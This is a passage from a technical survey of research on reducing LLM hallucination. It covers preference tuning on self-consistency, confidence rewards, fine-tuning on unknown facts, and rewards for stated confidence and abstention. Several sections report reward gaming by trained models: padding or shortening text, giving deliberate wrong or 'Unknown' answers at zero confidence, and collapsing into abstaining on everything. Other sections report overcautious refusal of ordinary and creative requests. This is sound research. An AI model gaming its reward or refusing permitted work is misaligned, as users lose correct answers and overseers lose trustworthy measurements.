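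TruthfulQA provides a small test of whether confident errors spread. After DPO on plain P(True), Llama 2's share of truthful answers fell from 50% to 45%, while more of its answers were informative. Llama 1's share of truthful answers rose from 30% to 43%. Both models improved with the trained judge.

Agreement can also be measured without generating questions. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, sampled several long responses to a prompt, checked how often each fact in one response appeared in the others, and treated responses whose facts recurred as the preferred ones. This scored 1.95 percentage points higher than a method that used outside supervision, averaged over two models (Phi-3 and Llama 3) and two sets of long-form questions.

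These methods share their choice of preferences, which seems to matter more than DPO itself. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 11% to 15% on a set of general instructions. Adding labels for factual correctness to the preferences reversed the effect.

A model can also use its confidence without any change to its weights. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on labelled answers. At each step of writing, they combined the probability of each of the model's top seven tokens with the probe's confidence in that token, and picked the token with the highest total. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method in which the model drafts claims with estimates of their reliability, then commits only to the reliable ones. This method improved long answers without outside information.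 Both results support the idea that a model's own confidence can help it choose what to write.

### Calibration after training

Tian and colleagues counted correct and incorrect facts but didn't report how well calibrated their tuned models were. Calibration was worth checking because the method trains the model to favor topics where its answers already agree, and because it uses DPO, which had damaged calibration in other models.

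*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests a version of Llama 2 similarly trained for factuality, but with reinforcement learning and a reward based on known answers to trivia questions. A reader, either a person or another language model, read a paragraph by this model and estimated how likely each possible answer to a trivia question was. These estimates had a much higher ECE than estimates based on paragraphs by a model trained to express uncertainty, which was at least as accurate. The factuality-trained model stated everything flatly, so readers couldn't tell which claims to doubt. The comparison doesn't show whether this model's token probabilities had become less calibrated.

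Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. They trained models on the models' own confidence and measured the ECE before and after. For each question, the model generated ten responses, one starting with each of its ten most probable first tokens. Confidence in a response was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the gap is 0.85.

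Van Niekerk and colleagues then ranked the ten responses by confidence and used the ranking for DPO and, separately, for reinforcement learning with a reward model, as in RLHF. They tested on two sets of arithmetic word problems (MultiArith and GSM8K) and one set of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy). Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model and test | Before | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
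|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4%, 0.208 | 71.6%, 0.251 | 78.1%, 0.184 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7%, 0.429 | 50.7%, 0.382 | 58.6%, 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1%, 0.074 | 96.1%, 0.105 | 98.8%, 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6%, 0.122 | 84.7%, 0.174 | 88.1%, 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 0.161 | 97.1%, 0.188 | 97.0%, 0.051 |

DPO made calibration worse in four of the five tests and lowered accuracy in four. Reinforcement learning from the same rankings raised accuracy in most tests, and calibration improved or stayed about the same.

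Rewarding confidence greatly improved calibration on ARC Easy because the model had been underconfident. Only 3% of its answers were wrong, too few for overconfidence to produce an ECE of 0.161. This explanation doesn't apply to models that are already overconfident, as they usually are after post-training. The tests also used reasoning and multiple-choice questions, so they can't show what happened to the biography models of Tian and colleagues.

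Some developers try to keep factuality training from changing the model's confidence. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model state its confidence in each claim it wrote. They found that a single reward for both correct claims and calibrated confidence worked badly. As the claims became more accurate, the easiest way to earn more reward was to state high confidence in every claim.

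They therefore trained the model's confidence first and its factual accuracy afterwards, and applied the later reward only to the words of the claims, not to the confidence figures. On biographies, this last stage raised accuracy slightly, from 64.7% to 65.9%, and left the ECE at about 0.19. The separation thus prevented further damage to calibration, but the ECE remained above the original model's 0.124. They labelled claims as true or false by searching for evidence, not from the model's own confidence.

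### When a model keeps training on its own answers

Tian and colleagues scored their responses once, before DPO began. Other methods recompute the reward as the model changes, so confidence gained in one round raises the reward in the next. Most of this work is on mathematics, where it is easy to tell which answers agree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards, and its classification also includes the method of van Niekerk and colleagues.

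In the simplest of these methods, the model answers a question many times and earns a reward of 1 for the most common answer, whether or not it is right, and 0 for any other. The earlier formula for rewards with a KL penalty then applies again in each round. With β = 1, a most common answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 80% after one full round, then to 92%, then to 97%. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 100% if every step raises it and the most common answer stays the same. In real training, each step moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way.

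Sampled answers become more accurate at first, since the training removes random sampling errors. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, training on the majority reward initially matched training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence and tuned the training settings for each, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

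How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the model write shorter and shorter responses, because every added token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy per token made it pad its responses with repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Training degraded more slowly with the majority reward and with self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

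To see whether training ever corrected an error, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The effects on other problems were less predictable. Training on problems where the model was mostly wrong still led it to the right answer on two problems it hadn't trained on, apparently because its confidence was a better guide to correctness on those two.

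*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) isolates the cause of the collapse by comparing training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. With all the majority answers, performance rose and then dropped sharply. Removing the wrong ones stabilized it, so the reinforced errors were the main problem. The majority answers had become less accurate before the drop, which gave the model worse and worse targets. However, removing the wrong answers requires an outside source of truth.

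Confidence can also outpace accuracy without accuracy collapsing. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) reports on a model trained on a small set of examples with self-certainty as the reward. Its accuracy rose steadily but levelled off below that of every other method in the comparison, while its self-certainty ended up the highest.

The risk of collapse depends on how much data the model trains on and how confident it is at the start. He et al. found that small training sets avoided collapse, and they recommend these rewards mainly for adapting a model to a few problems at a time. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse becomes more likely with more training problems and greater initial uncertainty, because changes for one problem affect the answers to others. Initially confident models remained stable in all 18 settings tested, even in runs ten times as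 long as usual, but none of their answers changed and accuracy stayed at its initial 80%.

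## Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference training, may cause some of the errors that factuality tuning with DPO is later meant to remove. According to a widely discussed hypothesis, training a model to state facts it didn't learn in pre-training teaches it to make claims it has no grounds for, even if every training example is true.

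Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the correct answer, "Hubbard County". If the model already knows this, it only has to learn the format. Otherwise, it can learn both where Benedict is and to name a place even when it doesn't know the answer. The set may contain the fact only once, but every unfamiliar example reinforces the habit of answering without knowing. The model could therefore pick up the habit long before it memorizes the facts, and then name a county whenever someone asks about an obscure town.

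If the hypothesis is right, the same example can harm one model but not another. Testing the hypothesis requires finding out what a particular model knows before fine-tuning.

### Known and unknown training facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the public database Wikidata. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took one answer at temperature zero and 16 at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

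| Category | At temperature zero | At temperature 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 34% |

Next, they built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions and fine-tuned the model on each. The test questions shared no people, places or other entities with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

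The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. With half of the training set Unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had memorized everything, and test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

This could mean that Unknown examples are harmful, or only that they take the place of more useful ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by removing the Unknown examples without replacing them. When they stopped training at the peak, removing the examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, models trained without them did better, and the gap grew with the number removed. The harm therefore comes from learning the unknown facts, and early stopping avoids most of it.

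A simple formula predicts test accuracy, in percent, from what the model has learned so far:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and Unknown examples it has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. Learning an entire Unknown half would therefore cost about four percentage points, which matches the observed drop. Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training set. Learning where obscure places are, for instance, could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

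Accuracy fell even on the best-known facts. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its peak and 55.8% after 50 passes.

The model reached a higher peak accuracy when trained on MaybeKnown facts (43.6%) than on HighlyKnown ones (40.5%), even though the HighlyKnown facts were more familiar. Most of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% rather than 60.1%. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model more reliable on facts it only partly knows, provided that the training examples include such facts.

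### The answer a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it has no answer, which a drop in accuracy doesn't show. They reasoned that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. Under the log loss, the best such blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the unfamiliar examples. They expected the model to make the same guess on unfamiliar questions after training.

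They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, they were always B or C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

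Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions if the "I don't know" labels match the gaps in its knowledge. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data with "I don't know", the model declined more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of these labels on random questions, the model declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

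The same problem affects reward models, which can learn to give high scores to claims they can't assess. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on responses written by GPT-3.5 and another on responses from Llama 2 7B, the model they were fine-tuning. Llama's responses on unfamiliar topics were mostly wrong and so had low scores, which taught the second reward model to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 64%, compared with 53% for the first. The number of true facts stayed about the same or rose. But FactScore supplied both the training labels and the final grades, as in the Wikipedia version of Tian and colleagues' method.

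### Training on the model's own answers

One way to avoid unfamiliar facts is to let the base model write the training answers itself. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without documents from a search system. With the documents, 55.4% of the facts in the biographies were correct, compared with 39.1% without. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on each set. The model trained on the more accurate biographies did worse, with 35.7% of its facts correct compared with 37.9% for the other.

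The difference was much larger with DPO. Training the model to prefer search-assisted biographies to its own lowered the share of correct facts to 23.5%. Training it on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by FactScore, raised the share to 41.6%.

FLAME extends this to general instructions. The model classifies each instruction by whether it calls for facts. The base model writes the training answers for factual instructions, guided by a few human-written examples. FLAME keeps the human answers for other instructions, such as requests for a story. The DPO stage uses the usual preference pairs for helpfulness and adds pairs for factual accuracy, which is scored against retrieved documents.

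The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B in facts per biography. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's replies to general instructions over those of the standard model in the third row.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Preferred to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Supervised, FLAME | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| Human answers, then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
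| Human answers, then DPO for accuracy only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME in both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME's supervised stage removed 7.3 wrong facts per biography, but also 1.2 correct ones. DPO for helpfulness added more wrong facts than correct ones, because its reward favours long, detailed replies. DPO for accuracy alone avoided this but made the model noticeably less helpful. The full method largely avoids that tradeoff, although more than half of the facts in its biographies are still wrong.

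Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, later applied the supervised part of FLAME to Qwen 3 4B, using the same collection of human-written conversations as Lin and colleagues, and found no improvement. The method trains on a base model's answers, including the false claims in them. Checking the answers against Wikipedia and removing unsupported claims did help, which suggests that errors in the samples were part of the problem. Such errors may matter more for a 4-billion-parameter model than for one with 70 billion.

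### Removing claims the model can't recall

Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answers. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

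About 79% of the claims that depended on factual knowledge remained. The next table compares the methods on biographies of 500 people, including an earlier method called UNIT, which removes claims that the model gives a low probability. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate and were calculated from the other figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
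|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the false or unsupported claims and about half of the correct ones, mainly by refusing to write anything about half of the people. UNIT removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost no correct ones. Recall Rewrite scores far higher on the paper's main metric, at 76.4 compared with 43.1 for UNIT, but this metric counts every refusal as perfectly accurate.

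The model also refused more questions it should have answered. On a test that mixes ordinary questions with questions about invented things, refusals rose from 51% to 79% on the invented things and, as calculated from the reported precision and recall, from about 24% to about 47% on the ordinary questions. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

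Since these methods differ in several ways, Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the factual claims in the other answers. After training on known claims only, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and the model refused to write 214 biographies. With an even mix of known and unknown claims, 39.5% were supported and the model refused 13. With unknown claims only, 39.1% were supported and it refused 4.

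This supports the hypothesis, but the harm didn't grow in proportion to the share of unknown claims. Kang and colleagues' idea of a default answer may explain why. If the training answers contain only known claims, every training example on an unfamiliar topic is a refusal. Once half of the claims are unknown, the training data also includes confident statements about unfamiliar topics, and the refusals lose most of their effect.

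### Adding an admission of doubt

Unknown examples can also be useful if their labels admit that the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the training set that was half Unknown, replacing each Unknown answer with "I don't know". At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all questions, this amounts to:

| Label for Unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
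|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The model gave 35 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 7 fewer right ones. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered, though it answered slightly fewer.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier method of this kind, R-Tuning, on Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. They asked the base model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. If the two matched, they added "I am sure" to the training example, and otherwise "I am unsure". The main version keeps the correct answer in both cases, so it still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, but it also teaches the model to mark them as doubtful.

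Average precision is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. By this measure, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 on MMLU with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU subjects absent from the training data, the scores were 77.4 and 67.4. The benefit was less consistent on another set of factual questions, where the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on new subjects with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning.

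The 13-billion-parameter model also refused over 95% of unanswerable questions on three tests, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. These figures don't measure needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

A variant of R-Tuning estimates what the model knows without using correct answers. It samples ten answers to each training question and marks the half of the questions with the least agreement as unsure. This variant had higher average precision than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues report that it also had a lower calibration error than ordinary fine-tuning. So agreement among a base model's sampled answers can help to label its own training data, although reducing that agreement to "sure" or "unsure" loses most of the detail.

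### Guessing or forgetting

Learning unknown facts could lower a model's accuracy by damaging what it already knows, without teaching it to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, revising the conclusion that Gekhman and colleagues drew in 2024. The 2026 paper first reproduces the drop in accuracy in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts.

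They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds reward the model for answering questions about unfamiliar places, so if guessing caused the harm, both should do similar harm. With a million invented facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

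Limited storage can't easily explain this difference either, because the model memorized all the facts in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues attribute it to interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so an adjustment that links Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. In their simplified mathematical model, the size of the push is proportional to the overlap between the two representations. Consistent with this, accuracy fell more as overlap increased in an experiment with 10,000 facts, by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points at the four degrees of overlap tested.

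This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the drop on known facts. It doesn't rule out that the model also learns to guess, because the test contained only questions the model could answer before. The model might also learn to answer questions about random identifiers without doing the same for ordinary names. Kang and colleagues tested unfamiliar questions and did find a learned default, so both effects probably occur.

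*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a measure that could help separate them: a fine-tuned model's log loss on people it has never encountered. Suppose each person attended one of 50 equally common universities. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each university a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9. If it instead gives 90% to a random university and spreads the rest evenly, its expected loss is about 6.1. A loss above 3.9 therefore indicates overconfidence about unfamiliar people, whether or not the model has forgotten anything.

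Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found another sign of damage to recall. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies, some before fine-tuning and some only during it. Learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in a question, so the name had less influence on the answer. Penalizing changes to the attention layers considerably reduced the loss of accuracy, so the weaker attention is probably part of the cause. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that training on poorly stored facts led models to give generic but plausible answers even when they had the relevant knowledge.

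The harm spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by about 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. A few unknown facts did much more damage when the training data contained no known facts of the same type, such as people's university subjects. Dang and colleagues report that their key findings held in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are much larger, and there are no comparable public tests of them.

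### Learning new facts with less damage

Developers sometimes want a model to learn new facts, such as a company's procedures, so they can't always remove everything unfamiliar from the training data. Dang and colleagues found that it helps to train on unknown facts first and put known ones, a fifth of the data, at the end. The resulting model was nearly as accurate on questions about invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on real-world questions. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

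Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and continued on known and unknown facts with the loss

L = log loss on the training answers + KL divergence from the frozen copy.

The second term compares the two models' next-token probabilities on the training examples. With this term, accuracy on well-known facts fell by only about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. Another option, if new facts aren't needed, is to train only the attention layers, which kept accuracy on known facts at 93% while the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

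Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts are mixed with other content. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. In a helpfulness test, a judge preferred 50.5% of the replies from ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% from self-distillation and 47.2% from attention-only training. Self-distillation therefore did not visibly reduce helpfulness, at least for this 1.5-billion-parameter model.

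*MixSD* (2026) instead changes the training answers. It builds them by combining the model's predictions with and without the new fact in the prompt, which keeps the wording close to what the model would write anyway. The method in *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) doesn't rely only on the model's own attempts, because reinforcement learning can't reward a right answer that the model never writes.

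## Rewarding stated confidence and abstention

A developer who labels some training questions "I don't know" decides in advance which ones the model should decline. Reinforcement learning can instead let the model decide and score its responses. What the model learns then depends on the scoring method, and the most common one favours guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

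They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, with fewer than five more right answers per 100 questions, but it also gives 56 more wrong ones. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come only from declining to answer.

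Kalai and colleagues also checked whether ten influential tests give credit for admitting uncertainty. Only WildBench gives any, and under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers trains the model to follow the same rule. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The share of test questions the model declined to answer fell from 32.5% to zero, while right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0% and wrong answers from 44.5% to 63.0%.

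In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%, an effect they called the "hallucination tax". Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the model's tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, and the benefit extended to factual questions.

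### Stating the penalty

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for errors and to tell the model how many. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (The first version of the 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

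Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, but stating the penalty in the question is new. It lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors would do more harm. A vaguer request may not be enough. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

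For the 2026 version, they added the scoring rule to every SimpleQA question and gave the questions to four leading models. The next table shows the models' average scores with a penalty of 1. The last column shows their scores with the check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
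|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The check also raised every model's score at every stated penalty. It helped even with no penalty, because the model then used it to choose the better of its two answers. The same check had lowered all four scores under ordinary accuracy grading, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

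But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They were given the rule and still answered far too often, so either their confidence was too high or they used it poorly. Training might fix either problem.

### Scoring confidence and correctness together

A model that states a confidence c with each answer lets the reader choose the threshold for accepting it. Rewarding the model with a proper scoring rule favours honest probabilities. But unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, the model also chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting.

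Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, let c be the model's stated confidence, and let the reward be the negative Brier score, −(y − c)². If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports c = p, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). For a best guess with a 60% chance of being right, that is −0.24. But a deliberately wrong answer, such as 1492 for the purchase of Alaska, gets the highest possible reward, 0, if the stated confidence is 0%. The log loss also rewards deliberately wrong answers in this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error has the same flaw as a measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

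Adding a point for correctness repairs the reward. It becomes y − (y − c)², with the expected value

p − p(1 − p) − (p − c)² = p² − (p − c)².

The second term is smallest when c = p, so stating confidence honestly still gives the highest average reward. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. The 60% guess now earns 0.36 on average, an alternative with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09, and the deliberate error still earns 0.

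Damani, Puri and colleagues used this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They reported that it gave better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others.

RLCR is closely related to the stated penalties. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that, apart from a constant bonus for right answers, every reward with the right incentives is a weighted combination of threshold rules. Imagine that the model takes a separate test for every threshold t, and that stating confidence c means answering in all the tests with t below c and abstaining in the rest. Give each test a weight of 2(1 − t). A right answer then earns

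∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong answer loses

∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = c².

RLCR uses exactly these rewards. It in effect trains a model for every threshold at once, with more weight on low thresholds.

If the point for correctness is too small relative to the calibration penalty, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. With twice the Brier penalty, an honest model with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so on those questions a deliberate error with zero stated confidence, which scores zero, is better than an honest attempt. With a point for correctness plus the log loss, Tan and colleagues put the break-even at about 65%.

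Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, instead recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR does, because RLCR's expected reward, p², is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to that reward, compared with 0.01 under a plain reward for correctness. RLCR therefore rewards a model very little for improving on the questions it is least likely to answer correctly.

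### The rewards compared

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model, with each of these rewards. The table shows their results on two of the four question sets. BigMath consists of maths problems. The modified HotpotQA contains questions about accompanying source texts. The researchers removed two of these texts at random, so the model sometimes had to rely on memory.

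| Reward | BigMath accuracy | BigMath ECE | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.317 | 42.0% | 0.551 |
| Log loss only | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.005 |
| Brier only | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.005 |
| Correctness and log loss | 63.4% | 0.083 | 9.5% | 0.024 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 67.1% | 0.039 | 28.6% | 0.041 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 66.8% | 0.024 | 41.7% | 0.064 |

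The pure scoring rules produced the best calibration in the table, but the resulting model was useless because it had learned to give non-answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

When the reward for a correct answer was too small, the model gave up selectively. With a reward that combined correctness and log loss, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 20.2% on the easiest HotpotQA questions and from 21.0% to 2.0% on the hardest. The damage also varied unpredictably between datasets. The double Brier penalty did almost no harm on BigMath but reduced accuracy to 0.02% on DeepMath-103K, another set of maths problems, so a developer who tried it on only one dataset could easily miss the problem.

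A reward with good incentives can still train a model poorly. One reward that met all of Tan and colleagues' conditions led to 26.4% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, compared with 42.4% when the reward was for correctness alone.

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points on the four question sets, but it greatly reduced the ECE on all of them. It also improved discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.82 on BigMath, compared with 0.53 after training for correctness alone.

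However, the low overall ECE hides errors in opposite directions. The RLCR model was underconfident by 9 points on the easy BigMath problems, where it was right 95% of the time, and overconfident by 19 points on the hard ones, where it was right 31% of the time. A user with mostly hard problems would find it poorly calibrated. These tests also used the same kinds of questions as the training, so they can't show whether the calibration carries over to new subjects.

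### Training with an option to abstain

The other approach lets the model abstain and gives that choice its own reward. TruthRL, a 2025 method, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that maximizes this reward answers when its chance of being right is above 50%.

Training can produce a model that never answers. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, accuracy dropped early at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest batch size, the model soon abstained on every question. It then stopped learning because every response earned the same reward.

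They blame how the training algorithm compares responses. TruthRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention is always above average, so the model learned to abstain before it learned which questions it could answer.

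A model can also get stuck never abstaining. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues first trained a model with a right-or-wrong reward, and it stopped abstaining altogether. A second stage that rewarded abstention had no effect because the samples contained no abstentions to reward.

KARL bases the reward on the group of answers sampled for each question. If at least one answer is right, right answers get 1, and wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. Training starts with a right-or-wrong reward on half of the data, so that the model explores what it can answer while keeping its ability to abstain. It then uses the group-based reward on all of the data.

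They trained only on Natural Questions and also tested on TriviaQA, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). Each cell gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, then the percentage it answered incorrectly, and the model declined to answer the rest.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
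|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7, 55.3 | 71.6, 27.1 | 55.8, 43.9 | 81.7, 18.0 |
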